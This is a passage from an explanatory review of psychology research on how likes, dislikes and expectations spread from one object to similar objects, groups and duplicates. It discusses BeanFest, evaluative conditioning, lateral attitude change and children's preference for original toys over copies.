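Their second experiment, with 208 students, tested this explanation. The students now played for points instead of survival, and half of them found out after every turn what a refused bean would have done. The learning asymmetry disappeared in this half, though they were just as free as the others to dwell on bad outcomes. It made no difference whether the instructions described the aim as winning points or as not losing them.

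The generalisation asymmetry remained whether or not students had this extra feedback. Across the whole experiment, new beans averaged −0.30 if they were nearer a bad bean, −0.14 if they were in the middle and +0.04 if they were nearer a good bean. All new beans together averaged −0.13, or −0.10 after the adjustment for learning.

Two more experiments encouraged some players to take risks. In one, with 130 students, some played for gains and solved mazes in which an animal was trying to reach food. Others played to avoid losses and solved mazes in which the animal was escaping from a predator. The food group accepted 69% of the beans and the predator group 56%. In the other experiment, with 137 students, either good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, or good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. Students accepted more beans when the good ones were worth more. In both experiments the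 bolder players had a smaller learning asymmetry, but after adjustment the groups did not differ reliably in how far they leaned towards calling new beans bad.

The last experiment shows that a mistaken dislike can persist. Seventy-five students received a handwritten tip, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some read that these beans were good and others that they were bad, and the tip was false for about half of the students. Students wrongly told that the beans were good soon discovered the mistake, and by the fourth encounter they were avoiding them as often as students correctly warned against them. Students wrongly told that the beans were bad mostly kept refusing them, and were much worse at judging them at the end.

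Transfer could make this problem worse. If one bad mushroom risotto puts a diner off every mushroom dish, she never finds out which ones she would have enjoyed.

The researchers also describe a simulation in which a small neural network learned the same 36 beans. When it received feedback only on beans it accepted, it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. Its judgements of new beans leaned towards "bad" when feedback was limited, but after adjustment for the learning asymmetry the average was only −0.05, not reliably different from zero. Fazio and colleagues infer that people come to the game already inclined to give more weight to a bad resemblance than a good one. This is plausible, but the adjusted averages for people were only −0.10 to −0.13, and the network could have had a small asymmetry of its own that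 the simulation's ten runs were too few to detect.

### Strong and mild attitudes

In the experiments with equal stakes, good and bad beans had equally large effects. Shook, Fazio and Eiser (2007), in *Attitude generalization*, gave some beans values of +10 or −10 and others values of only +2 or −2. They expected that a strong liking might then outweigh a mild dislike. To separate the spread of attitudes from how well the 160 students had learned them, they calculated a ratio for each new bean:

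generalisation ratio = 0.5 − (p − r) / (p − n)

Here r is the average judgement of the new bean, p is the average for the nearest good region and n is the average for the nearest bad region. The ratio is +0.5 if students judged the new bean exactly like the good beans, −0.5 if exactly like the bad ones, and zero if halfway between. For example, if p = 0.4, n = −0.6 and r = −0.3, the ratio is 0.5 − 0.7/1.0 = −0.2, so students judged the new bean more like the bad ones.

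| Value of the nearest region | Value of the competing region | Generalisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 | −0.23 |
| +10 | −10 | +0.07 |
| −10 | +2 | −0.23 |
| +10 | −2 | +0.21 |
| −2 | +10 | −0.12 |
| +2 | −10 | +0.02 |

The first two rows show the generalisation asymmetry again. It disappears in the next two rows, where a strong liking spread about as far as a strong dislike when the competing attitude was mild. Mild attitudes hardly spread when they competed with strong ones, and neither of the last two figures was reliably different from zero.

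Case-based decision theory can explain why strong attitudes matter more, because it multiplies similarity by utility. It can also explain the first two rows if students had an aspiration level above zero. A student who hopes for 2 points from each bean would treat +10 as +8 and −10 as −12. But she would also treat +2 as 0 and −2 as −4. A strong dislike should therefore have spread further than a strong liking when the competing region was mild, but it spread only barely further.

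Shook and colleagues ran their statistical tests across beans rather than students, so their results are better evidence that the pattern holds for many different beans than that it would hold for a new group of people.

### Do dislikes spread further than likes?

Because the test allows only two answers, a player who has no idea about a new bean might call it bad to be safe. Ram and Liberman (2019), in *The relative contribution of response bias and weighting-of-similarity bias to negative asymmetry*, added a third answer, "cannot be evaluated". People chose it more often for beans that were less like the ones they knew, and the generalisation asymmetry shrank but didn't disappear. The new option made no more difference for the least familiar beans than for the others. It should have made the most difference there if caution were the whole explanation, because people knew least about those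 beans. Ram and Liberman conclude that people avoid unfamiliar objects largely because they believe them to be bad.

Their study, done outside the group that invented BeanFest, also confirms the asymmetry. That group had found it in all four of the 2004 experiments that reported on new beans. The result is fairly firm within this game, but it is much less clear that dislikes spread further than likes in general.

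In the conference poster *Valence Asymmetries in Generalizations*, Banker, Klusowski and Zauberman report the opposite for members of the same category. They told participants about a good or bad restaurant whose owner came from a particular country, then asked about another restaurant whose owner came from the same country. They asked similar questions about films by directors from the same country and salespeople from the same college. A second group learned that an investment banker was honest or dishonest and judged another from the same college. The two groups had 627 and 413 people, and the researchers analysed only those who had initially expected the second case to be exactly average. Good news about the first case raised these people's estimates of the second more than bad news lowered them.

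In a further study with 998 people, participants thought that good qualities were more likely than bad ones to generalise, and that it was more acceptable to assume they would. This suggests that people may avoid extending a bad impression of someone to their compatriots because doing so seems prejudiced. But Banker and colleagues report that social desirability didn't moderate the effect.

The results may conflict with BeanFest's because the tasks differ. A new bean usually resembles both good and bad beans, so the player has to weigh one resemblance against the other. Banker's participants heard about only one restaurant, good or bad, so they had no competing resemblance to weigh. They also had no reason to fear a mistake, whereas BeanFest players had just been losing points to bad beans.

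Good things may also be more alike than bad ones. Alves reviews evidence that people see good things as more similar to one another than bad things, and the people they like as more similar than the people they dislike. The proposed reason is that most qualities have one good range with a bad range on either side. Soup can be too hot or too cold, too salty or too bland, but good soups all fall in between. If restaurants are like this, knowing a good one helps people recognize other good ones more than knowing a bad one helps them recognize other bad ones.

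Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026), in *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, call explanations like this "distinctiveness-driven". On this view, people react more strongly to bad things only because bad things are usually rarer and more varied, so the difference should vanish when good and bad things are equally common and varied. On the rival "valence-driven" view, people react to badness itself, because threats matter for survival. BeanFest has three good and three bad regions, with the values swapped for half of the players, yet the generalisation asymmetry still appears. This favours the valence-driven view, unless players bring habits from a world where bad things are rarer.

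Rarity matters in evaluative conditioning. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found no sign that unpleasant pairings had stronger effects than pleasant ones. In their own preregistered studies with 785 people, the rarer kind of pairing had the stronger effect. But these results concern how strongly people come to like or dislike the paired item itself, not how far that liking or disliking then spreads.

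An experiment with faces shows that "spreading further" can also mean two different things. In *Conditioned generalization of social anxiety effects based on positive and negative social evaluations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed 45 people three faces. One usually came with praise (such as "you are really funny"), one usually came with criticism (such as "you are really selfish") and one came with neither. They then blended each of the first two faces with the third in steps of 20%. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to receive an evaluation after each face.

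| Face | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Original face | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| 80% original | 5.70 | 5.18 |
| 60% original | 4.60 | 3.79 |
| 40% original | 2.66 | 3.20 |
| 20% original | 2.53 | 2.82 |
| Face with no evaluation | 2.58 | 2.58 |

Expectations of criticism were higher than expectations of praise for the original face and its closest lookalikes, but expectations of praise extended to less similar faces. Expectations of criticism were back at the baseline by the 40% face, while expectations of praise were still reliably above it at 20%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that criticism generalises more. But they also say that a flatter slope means wider generalisation, and by that measure praise generalised more (its slope was 0.48, against 0.71 for criticism). In a second experiment, online with 54 people, expectations of praise and criticism didn't reliably differ.

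In *The impact of emotional valence on generalization gradients*, Alcalá, Martínez-Tomás and colleagues (2024) taught students that a word such as "hateful" led to a fictitious shock and a word such as "positive" did not, or the reverse. The further a new word's pleasantness was from that of the shock word, the less the 106 students in the analysis expected a shock. People can evidently judge similarity by pleasantness itself. But the main analysis combines students who learned to expect shocks after pleasant words with those who learned to expect them after unpleasant ones, so it doesn't show which expectation spread further.

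*Positive Versus Negative Valence* (Fazio, Pietri and colleagues, 2015), a review of their later work, reports that dislikes spread further than likes on average in BeanFest, but that the reverse is true for some players. A player's tendency in the game predicts how she judges unfamiliar situations elsewhere, including how sensitive she is to rejection and how willing she is to take risks. In *Weighting Positive versus Negative*, Pietri, Fazio and Shook found that this tendency didn't correlate with people's answers to questionnaires about how they weigh good and bad, so people may not know their own tendency.

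The 2015 review cautions against any general claim that bad outweighs good. It cites research on first impressions in which bad behaviour counted for more when people judged someone's honesty, but good performance counted for more when they judged ability. A single theft is strong evidence of dishonesty, but a single bad game of chess is weak evidence of poor ability, because even good players sometimes play badly. On present evidence, the finding that dislikes spread more widely than likes seems best limited to choices like those in BeanFest, where an object resembles both good and bad ones.

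### Mistaking one thing for another

A BeanFest player may call a new bean bad because she expects similar beans to have similar effects, or because she mistakes it for a bean that lost her 10 points. Only the first counts as transfer, and the game can't show which is happening.

Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, tried to separate them in an online experiment with 140 people. Participants saw flower-like shapes that ranged from round to spiky. The researchers measured how large a difference in spikiness each person needed to tell two flowers apart. They then gave each person a row of nine flowers, spaced so that the person could tell neighbours apart 60% of the time in some rounds and 80% in others. In each round, a recorded scream followed the middle flower on 25%, 50% or 75% of its appearances. Participants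 then rated how likely a scream was to follow each flower, from 0 to 100%, without hearing any more screams.

You can't tell confusion from transfer by looking at average ratings. Suppose someone expects the middle flower to scream half the time. If she mistakes the neighbouring flower for the middle one on two of four occasions, she might rate the neighbour 50, 0, 50 and 0, which averages 25. Someone who can tell the two apart but expects similar flowers to behave similarly might rate the neighbour about 25 every time. Verra and colleagues therefore fitted their models to the individual ratings.

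In the confusion model, a person gives a flower either the rating she learned for the middle flower or zero, apart from a general tendency to rate everything higher or lower. In the transfer model, her rating changes gradually with distance. One version of it is

rating = a + V × 2 / (1 + e^(d²/λ))

where V is what she expects of the middle flower, d is the distance from it, λ sets how widely the expectation spreads, and a is the general tendency to rate high or low. With V = 50, λ = 4 and a = 0, the ratings at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are about 44, 27, 10 and 2. This curve is bell-shaped, so it falls slowly at first, unlike Shepard's exponential. In the other version, ratings keep rising towards one end of the row and keep falling towards the other.

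Each person did six rounds, which gave 840 sets of ratings. The transfer model fitted 85% of them better than the confusion model did. In 447 sets, ratings rose towards one end, so that the spikiest flower, for example, seemed more dangerous than the one that had screamed. Confusion can't easily explain this, because the flower that screamed was in the middle of the range, and the flowers at the ends are the hardest to mistake for it. Among people who mostly gave ratings of this sort, 76% said afterwards that they had worried about meeting an even more dangerous flower, compared with 21% of those whose ratings were mostly bell-shaped.

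Confusion looks more important if we consider only the 393 bell-shaped sets, where either explanation could work. The confusion model fitted 128 of these better, or about a third. This figure is approximate, because the method picked the wrong model in about 15% of tests on simulated ratings. The researchers also excluded people who did poorly on an initial test of telling the flowers apart, and those people might have confused them more often. Expectations also spread more widely when neighbouring flowers were harder to tell apart, so perception affected the results in this way too.

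The researchers also measured trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to feel anxious. More anxious participants expected slightly more screams, especially from the flowers least like the middle one, and the transfer model's advantage over the confusion model was slightly greater for their ratings. The correlation between anxiety and this advantage was only 0.1, so anxiety accounts for about 1% of the variation. Verra and colleagues also didn't preregister the study or try to change anyone's anxiety, so the phrase "driven by" in the title is too strong. The result may not apply to anxiety disorders, because they excluded people with a current diagnosis of mental illness.

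### Expecting harm and disliking

In this experiment, an expectation spread from flower to flower. Someone can expect a flower to scream and still find it pretty, or dislike a flower that is harmless. The BeanFest test also doesn't directly measure liking, since it asks whether a bean is good or bad for the player. Fazio and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, pointing out that most people think well of vitamin pills but rarely say they like them.

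Zhang's online experiment measured both expectations and feelings. After the initial training, participants expected an evaluation about equally after the criticism face and the praise face (6.40 and 6.39 out of 9), but they reported more negative feelings about the criticism face (4.46, against 3.13). When they then saw the blended faces, their expectations stayed above the baseline as far as the 40% face. Their feelings about criticism and praise differed reliably only for the original faces and the 80% blends. Dislike may therefore spread less far than the expectation of something unpleasant. But participants rated their expectations on every trial and their feelings only once per face, at the end, so the experiment was less likely to detect small differences in feeling.

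## From one example to its category and to related objects

A customer insulted by one employee of a company may think less of the company and of another employee, even if the two employees look nothing alike. In this case the evaluation spreads through group membership rather than resemblance. Psychologists have mostly studied this with evaluative conditioning, in which people see neutral things together with pleasant or unpleasant ones.

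### An evaluative conditioning experiment, step by step

Glaser and Kuchenbrandt (2017), in *Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning*, ran four such experiments on students. In the first, the students imagined being scientists visiting a planet with two tribes. The Metis had a triangle on their heads, and the Trisons had an antenna.

1. Half of the students learned about the tribes before they saw any aliens. The others learned about them only after step 2.
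2. An alien appeared on the screen for 1.5 seconds. A tenth of a second later, a landscape appeared for 1.5 seconds, supposedly showing where that alien lived. For some students, four Metis came with pleasant landscapes and four Trisons with unpleasant ones, and for the rest it was the other way round. Each alien appeared with its landscape six times.
3. The students rated these eight aliens and eight new ones on a scale from −100 to +100. They then rated the two tribes.
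4. For each of the original aliens, the students said whether a pleasant or an unpleasant picture had followed it. Psychologists call this knowledge contingency awareness.

The second experiment used the same aliens. The third used drawings of men who supposedly worked for two electronics companies and wore the company's name on their shirts. Pictures of the men's last holiday replaced the landscapes, and the unpleasant ones included a mouldy corner of a room. The fourth used photographs of real men, with a company logo in the corner of each photograph.

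The table shows how many points higher the students rated the individuals and groups on the pleasant side than those on the unpleasant side. Each figure averages the two versions of the experiment, so differences in looks between the groups cancel out.

| Experiment | Original individuals | New individuals | Tribe or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aliens (111 students) | 37 | 40 if told about the tribes first; 10 (not reliable) if told afterwards | 48 |
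| 2. Aliens (144 students): told to memorise the pairings | 57 | 50 | 66 |
| 2. Only told to watch | 51 | 51 | 46 |
| 2. Distracted | −2 (not reliable) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| 3. Drawn employees (118 students): told to memorise | 43 | 15 | 38 across all three groups |
| 3. Only told to watch | 20 | No reliable effect | (see above) |
| 3. Distracted | 8 (not reliable) | No reliable effect | (see above) |
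| 4. Photographed employees (118 students) | 20 | No reliable effect overall | 38 |

### Unseen members and the group itself

Liking spread strongly to new aliens, as long as students knew about the tribes from the start, but much less to new employees. In the fourth experiment, it spread to new employees only if the company's logo was on their photographs, and then only among students who remembered the pairings well. The researchers had told everyone which company each man worked for, so knowing this wasn't enough. Glaser and Kuchenbrandt point out that real faces differ in many ways, any of which can affect how much people like them.

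Opinions of the companies changed more than opinions of new employees, and in the fourth experiment they changed almost twice as much as opinions of the original men. Glaser and Kuchenbrandt suggest that liking passes from the original members to the group and then to new members, who are a step further away. Their exploratory analyses fit this idea.

But some of the change in the groups' ratings may not be transfer. If a student knows that a man works for a company, pairing him with a pleasant or unpleasant picture also pairs the company with it, which could change her opinion of the company directly. The students who learned about the tribes after the pairings provide better evidence, because they had no tribe in mind during the pairings. Those who remembered the pairings well still preferred the tribe associated with pleasant pictures. In the fourth experiment, liking for the company logos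 didn't reliably change, so the change in the company ratings wasn't simply due to students liking the logos more.

A group's associations can even outweigh an individual member's own. Glaser and Kuchenbrandt describe a study by Hütter and colleagues in which most short-haired faces appeared with pleasant pictures but a few appeared with unpleasant ones. Participants evaluated those few favourably too. The favourable evaluations spread less reliably to short-haired faces that had never appeared in the pairings.

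Glaser and Kuchenbrandt used only invented groups, partly because teaching people to dislike a real group would be unethical. They conclude that an earlier attempt to reduce racial prejudice by pairing pictures of Black people with pleasant things produced no reliable improvement. People already have opinions of real groups, so a few dozen pairings may change those opinions much less than they change opinions of invented groups.

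### Remembering the pairings

In the first experiment, students whose memory for the pairings was one standard deviation above average preferred new aliens on the pleasant side by 56 points if they had known about the tribes from the start, and by 32 points if they hadn't. For students one standard deviation below average, the preferences were 15 and −11 points, neither reliably different from zero.

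This doesn't show that remembering the pairings makes liking spread. The memory test came after the ratings, so a student who liked an alien might have guessed that it had come with pleasant landscapes. In the second experiment, Glaser and Kuchenbrandt therefore distracted some of the students by having them press keys in response to letters on the screen and count them. The distracted students got 49% of the memory questions right, no better than guessing, compared with 88% for those who just watched. They showed no preference between the new aliens, but none between the original aliens either, so there was no liking that could spread. The experiment shows that distraction prevents conditioning, but leaves open whether people need to remember the pairings for an existing liking to spread.

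In the third experiment, a milder distraction left memory at 73%. The distracted students had no reliable preference between the original men, but distraction didn't reliably change the effect on the companies' ratings. In the fourth experiment, even students with relatively poor memory preferred the company on the pleasant side by about 26 points. Glaser and Kuchenbrandt suggest that some students may have learned which company went with unpleasant pictures without learning much about each man.

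### Training on varied examples

Someone who has a good experience with one employee of a company could attribute it to that employee, but good experiences with five different employees suggest more clearly that the company is the reason. Researchers have found that variety helps people generalise in other kinds of learning too. In one study, infants who had learned to associate a sound with an animal category extended the association to unfamiliar members only if they had met several animals from that category.

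In *Variability and abstraction in evaluative conditioning*, Reichmann, Hütter and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same is true of liking. They used figures resembling Chinese characters, grouped into four categories by a shared component. Some participants saw one character from each category with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, and others saw several from each. Everyone then rated new characters from the same categories.

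Training on varied characters made the pairings' effects spread more to new characters. A pooled analysis of four experiments estimated the effect of variety at 19.91, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 7.09. This figure measures how variety changed the difference between the pairings' effects on trained and new characters, so it could partly reflect weaker effects on the trained ones. In the early experiments, participants in the varied group also saw more characters in total (20 instead of 4). The third experiment made the totals equal to test whether variety within a category was responsible.

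There are two rival explanations. On the abstraction account, people who see varied examples store what the examples have in common and lose some of the detail. On the "broadness" account, they store each example in full, but a new example is more likely to resemble at least one stored example when there are more of them in memory.

Reichmann and colleagues explain abstraction by cue competition, in which the components of a character compete to predict the picture that follows. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning from 1972, shows how this could work. Suppose each component's weight starts at zero, and a learner's liking for a character is the sum of its components' weights. After every pleasant picture, she subtracts this sum from 1 and adds a small fixed fraction of the difference to the weight of each component she has just seen.

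If she only ever sees component A with component B, their weights grow together until each reaches 0.5. A new character that combines A with an unfamiliar component then gets a liking of 0.5. If she instead sees A equally often with five different partners, A gains weight every time, but each partner gains only a fifth as often. A's weight approaches 5/6 and each partner's approaches 1/6, so the new character gets 0.83. She likes the trained characters just as much as before, since 5/6 + 1/6 = 1, but more of that liking comes from A.

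The researchers added two tests to separate the accounts. In the first, participants tried to recognise the characters they had seen. If varied training makes people forget details, they should more often mistake new characters for old ones. In the second, participants rated the components separately. Under the abstraction account, people with varied training should have stronger feelings about the shared component than about its partners, in line with the weights of 5/6 and 1/6. People trained on a single character should feel much the same about both of its components.

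The component ratings seem a better test than recognition errors. Someone who stores every example in full may also make more recognition errors after varied training, because a new character resembles five stored ones instead of one and so feels more familiar. Reichmann and colleagues propose that cue competition determines how people represent the characters in memory, which favours abstraction. But people could store some examples in detail and also learn which component matters.

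Attention can also determine which similarities make liking spread. *Feature-Specific Attention Allocation Modulates the Generalization of Recently Acquired Likes and Dislikes* reports three experiments that directed participants' attention to one feature, such as gender or age. Liking spread only to new items that resembled the original ones in that feature.

### Following a rule or a resemblance

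People sometimes know a rule that contradicts what similarity would suggest. In *How do we learn to like and dislike?*, Högden (2019) describes five experiments, run with Christoph Stahl and Christian Unkelbach, that adapted Shanks and Darby's task about foods and allergies. Participants saw geometric shapes with pictures of either appealing baby mammals or unpleasant reptiles. If two shapes each appeared with mammals when shown alone, they appeared with a reptile when shown together, and the reverse was true for shapes that each appeared with reptiles.

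The test used new combinations of familiar shapes. Suppose shapes I and J had each appeared with mammals, but never with each other. Someone judging by resemblance would call the combination a mammal and like it, while someone following the rule would call it a reptile and, presumably, dislike it. The table shows how participants who could state the rule sorted the new combinations, and how much all participants liked them on a scale from 1 to 9.

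| Experiment | Participants who could state the rule | Share they sorted as mammals: rule says mammal / rule says reptile | Average liking: rule says mammal / rule says reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 77 | 83% / 12% | 4.20 / 5.46 |
| Second, with feedback | 18 of 81 | 70% / 22% | 4.05 / 5.96 |
| Second, without feedback | 27 of 80 | 59% / 24% | 4.39 / 5.60 |
| Third, most participants told the rule | 68 of 118 | 75% / 23% | 4.56 / 5.02 |

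Participants who knew the rule used it for sorting. But participants liked the combinations that should have been reptiles more than those that should have been mammals. Knowing the rule made no reliable difference to liking in these four experiments. The gap in liking was smallest in the third experiment, where most people knew the rule, so the rule may have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

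Högden's last experiment, with 79 people, suggests that liking can follow rules. This time, participants learned to sort the shapes as "positive" or "negative", and only later rated how strongly they associated each combination with mammals or reptiles. The mammal–reptile ratings now followed resemblance, even among the 33 people who knew the rule. But knowing the rule affected positive–negative sorting and reduced the influence of resemblance on liking from 2.87 points to 0.94. Högden concludes that people are more likely to apply a rule when the test is similar to the task in which they learned it.

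This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the original pattern. In the last experiment, people who knew the rule sorted as positive 52% of the combinations that should have been positive and 36% of those that should have been negative, a difference that could be due to chance. Högden also cites work by Zanon, De Houwer and Gast in which indirect measures of liking did follow a similar rule. The rule in the last experiment was also odd, and people might apply a more natural one to their likes, such as that two tasty foods can be awful together. Högden's example is pizza and pineapple.

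Young children's liking also did not follow a rule they seemed to know. In *Liked for their looks*, Halbeisen, Schneider and Walther (2020) showed two cartoon characters to 139 children aged three to six, pairing one with pleasant pictures and the other with unpleasant ones. The children's liking spread to characters that looked similar, but not to characters grouped with the originals by a sorting rule, even though there was evidence that the children had learned the rule.

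### Categories without a shared appearance

In *Hippocampus mediates conceptual generalization of pain modulation*, Sutterlin-Guindon, Wager and Koban (2026) tested whether learning about one pain cue changes how much pain people feel after another cue that is related in meaning. A photograph of a dog and the written word "horse", for example, look different but both refer to animals. The 36 participants learned that a picture from one category, such as an animal, came before high or medium heat on the calf, and that a picture from another, such as a vehicle, came before low or medium heat. They then saw other animals and vehicles as photographs, drawings or words, each followed by the same medium heat (49 °C).

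On average, the category of the new cue made no reliable difference to how much pain people reported, but it did make a difference for those who had learned to expect more pain after the original high-pain cue. This fits the finding that liking spreads further among people who remember the pairings. The statistical evidence is weak, though. The p-value was 0.03, but the reported 95% interval (−0.01 to 0.49) includes zero. Sutterlin-Guindon and colleagues also found that activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, accounted for some of the link between category and pain. The amygdala, which responds to threats, also responded to the category, but its activity didn't account for differences in pain.

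The participants also rated how similar each new cue was to the original ones, and the researchers compared these ratings with three models. The category model, which treated all animals as alike and all vehicles as alike, had a correlation of 0.83 with the ratings. The exemplar model, which treated only different forms of the same thing as alike, such as a photograph of a dog and the word "dog", had a correlation of 0.63. The third model, which used an image-recognition network to measure visual similarity, had a correlation of 0.21.

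This result is about judgements of similarity, so it doesn't show that pain spreads by category. It also does little to settle the dispute between abstraction and stored examples, because the exemplar model assigned no similarity to a dog and a horse, while the usual theories of stored examples allow for degrees of similarity. Someone could compare every new animal with a remembered dog, find them all fairly similar to it, and give ratings close to those of the category model.

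### When people reject the change

The lateral attitude change model of Glaser and colleagues also covers cases where people have a reason to resist what they learn. In generalisation, people change their stated evaluations of both the focal object, which they learned about, and the lateral objects, which are related to it. In displacement, they change only their stated evaluations of the lateral objects. A project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, gives a real-world example of each. In the example of generalisation, friendly contact with immigrants improved people's attitudes to both immigrants and gay men. In the example of displacement, members of a majority who heard a minority's arguments on one topic kept their opinion on that topic but changed their opinion on a related one.

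Suppose a rival restaurateur tells the diner that the mushroom risotto is disgusting. According to the model, her automatic reactions to the risotto and to similar dishes become a little worse, and she then decides whether to accept these reactions. If she trusts him, she will say that she likes both the risotto and the gnocchi less, which is generalisation. If she remembers that he is a rival, she may show displacement, dismissing what he said about the risotto without thinking to correct her view of the gnocchi, which he never mentioned.

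The model also predicts that generalisation will be strongest for the most similar dishes. Displacement should be strongest for moderately similar ones, because if the diner distrusts the claim about one mushroom risotto, she will probably apply the same correction to another.

The evidence is much better for generalisation than for displacement. In three experiments, Linne, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral attitude change: Stalking the elusive displacement effect*, gave 471 people positive and negative ratings of various products. Changes in people's evaluations of these products spread to unrated products, especially more similar ones. In the third experiment, encouraging people to value consistency increased the spread. Telling people not to trust the ratings weakened the spread but didn't produce displacement.

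The results of the space-alien experiment by Bohner and colleagues were almost the opposite of what the model predicts. The researchers measured automatic reactions by briefly showing an alien before an unrelated Chinese character and asking whether the character seemed positive or negative. Women who weren't told to ignore the pairings called the character positive 64% of the time after the alien on the pleasant side and 52% after the one on the unpleasant side. For women told to act as if they had never seen the pairings, the figures were 55% and 56%. The instruction removed the effect on automatic reactions, which should survive according to the model, but didn't reliably reduce the effect on stated ratings.

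*Priming as a moderator of lateral attitude change* (Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues, 2020) reports two further experiments, with 331 people in total, that tested whether priming, which means bringing something to mind beforehand, could direct the spread. The first experiment used pictures of dinosaurs and primed one of two lateral dinosaurs. Automatic reactions to the focal dinosaurs tended to move in the opposite direction from the pairings, and this reversed pattern spread more to the primed lateral dinosaur than to the other. The second experiment used social groups and primed either gender or age. The pairings didn't change evaluations of the focal groups, so the experiment couldn't properly test whether priming directs the spread.

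*Targeting one Attitude to Change Another* (Linne, 2021) assesses the model using six experiments with 1,024 people, which probably include the three on products. Linne found strong evidence for generalisation in people's stated opinions, with changes spreading from values such as equality to several related policies. Some results suggested that changes to a broad value spread further than changes to a specific policy. Evidence for displacement was weaker. In one experiment, a right-wing populist source that most participants rejected influenced them more on topics it hadn't mentioned. Linne concludes that there isn't enough evidence to accept the model in its current form. This seems right, because the model's distinctive claim is about how automatic reactions spread before people accept or reject them, and its predictions about those reactions have done badly.

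### When the second object moves the other way

These experiments give a rough guide to how far an evaluation will spread. It is most likely to spread strongly when the evaluation of the first object has clearly changed and people can easily see what links the two objects. It spreads less when people distrust the source or have a lot of other information about the second object. If the evaluation of the first object hasn't changed, even automatically, there is usually nothing to spread. It is much harder to predict when the evaluation of the second object will move in the opposite direction, which psychologists call contrast.

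In *Lateral attitude change in social groups*, Ebbeler (2020) found contrast in several of five studies, meaning that evaluations of one group moved in the opposite direction to those of another. In the first two, people read an invented newspaper article about Sinti and Roma that was either favourable or unfavourable. After the favourable version, they evaluated Romanians more negatively than after the unfavourable one. This difference appeared in an indirect measure in the first study and in stated opinions in the second. Evaluations of Chinese people, a less similar group, didn't reliably change. In the third study, bringing positive stereotypes of Germans to mind made people evaluate Greeks more negatively, and negative stereotypes had the opposite effect. In the fourth, about Turks, there was no effect on ratings of four other groups, but people's associations with the groups similar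 to Turks changed in the same direction as their thoughts about Turks.

With real groups, recent news or personal experience could explain some of this. Ebbeler's last study therefore used two invented groups, presenting the Laapians negatively and the Niffians positively or neutrally. Statistical analysis indicated that worse evaluations of the Laapians led to better evaluations of the Niffians, both at first and at a later measurement. The analysis can't rule out that something else affected both evaluations, but the result doesn't depend on prior opinions of the groups.

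Contrast could arise because people compare the groups, much as diners expected less of a restaurant when its neighbours had better ratings. A rating shows only the net effect of contrast and transfer, as with the botched risotto and the gnocchi.

But this doesn't tell us in advance which effect will be larger. Similarity reliably increases generalisation between products, but it is a poor guide to contrast. In Ebbeler's first two studies, contrast affected the more similar group, the Romanians. In the third, it affected the Greeks, whom Ebbeler had chosen as less similar to Germans than Austrians were. Poor memory for the pairings doesn't explain contrast either. In Glaser and Kuchenbrandt's fourth experiment, students with poor memory rated new employees about 13 points lower if their company was on the pleasant side, provided the logo was visible. In the first experiment, which used aliens,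 such students showed no reliable contrast.

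## Valuing one particular thing and not its duplicate

Many people would refuse to swap a wedding ring for an exact replica, even if they were also offered some money. Yet if evaluations spread through similarity, a perfect copy should be valued as much as the original. At a distance of zero, Shepard's formula gives e⁰ = 1, so a response should carry over in full. In Dietrich and List's model, a person must be indifferent between two options with the same salient properties. Duplicates are therefore the best place to look for things that people value separately.

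### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom offered three- to six-year-old children copies of their own toys. Some of the children brought an attachment object, which is a toy or blanket that they regularly slept with and had owned for at least a third of their lives. The others brought a toy they merely liked.

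An experimenter showed each child a "copying machine" made of two boxes and put a green block in one box. The machine buzzed, and then each box held a green block. (Someone had slipped in the second block from behind.) The experimenter then offered to copy the child's toy and asked whether the child wanted to keep the original or the copy.

Thomas (2018), in *Does childhood toys carry the same value?*, reports that every child with an ordinary toy agreed to let the machine copy it, and almost two thirds of them chose the copy. Of the 22 children with attachment objects, four refused to let the machine copy them, and 13 of the other 18 wanted the original back. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* puts the refusals at a quarter, slightly more than four in 22. Ownership alone doesn't explain the preference for the original, since most of the children with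 ordinary toys chose the copy.

But a child who doubts that the machine works has more to lose by trusting it with a beloved blanket. Hood and Bloom's second study helps with this problem. They put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or that it had belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, so they evidently trusted the machine to copy silver, but they valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy.

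The children may not have trusted the machine to copy everything. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a similar trick to "duplicate" a live hamster. Five- and six-year-olds thought the duplicate shared more of the hamster's physical properties than its memories. If children think of a blanket in a similar way, they may prefer the original because they believe the copy lacks something.

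According to *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, up to 60% of children in Western countries have an attachment object, but the rates are significantly lower in cultures where children spend much of the day and night close to their mothers.

### Original paintings

*The Disciples at Emmaus* lost most of its value when people learned that it was a forgery by Han van Meegeren and not a Vermeer, though the painting hadn't changed. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations for why people value originals. One is that people value the creative act behind the work, which the researchers call performance. The other is contagion, the belief that an object keeps something of a person who has touched it.

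*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the paintings similar values. The rest read that one artist had copied the other, and they gave the original an especially high value and the copy an especially low one. Both groups judged the same two paintings, so only the story they read could explain the difference.

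In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of using machinery, but this made far less difference to the furniture. Sculpting by hand is also a different performance from using machinery, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of touch from that of skill.

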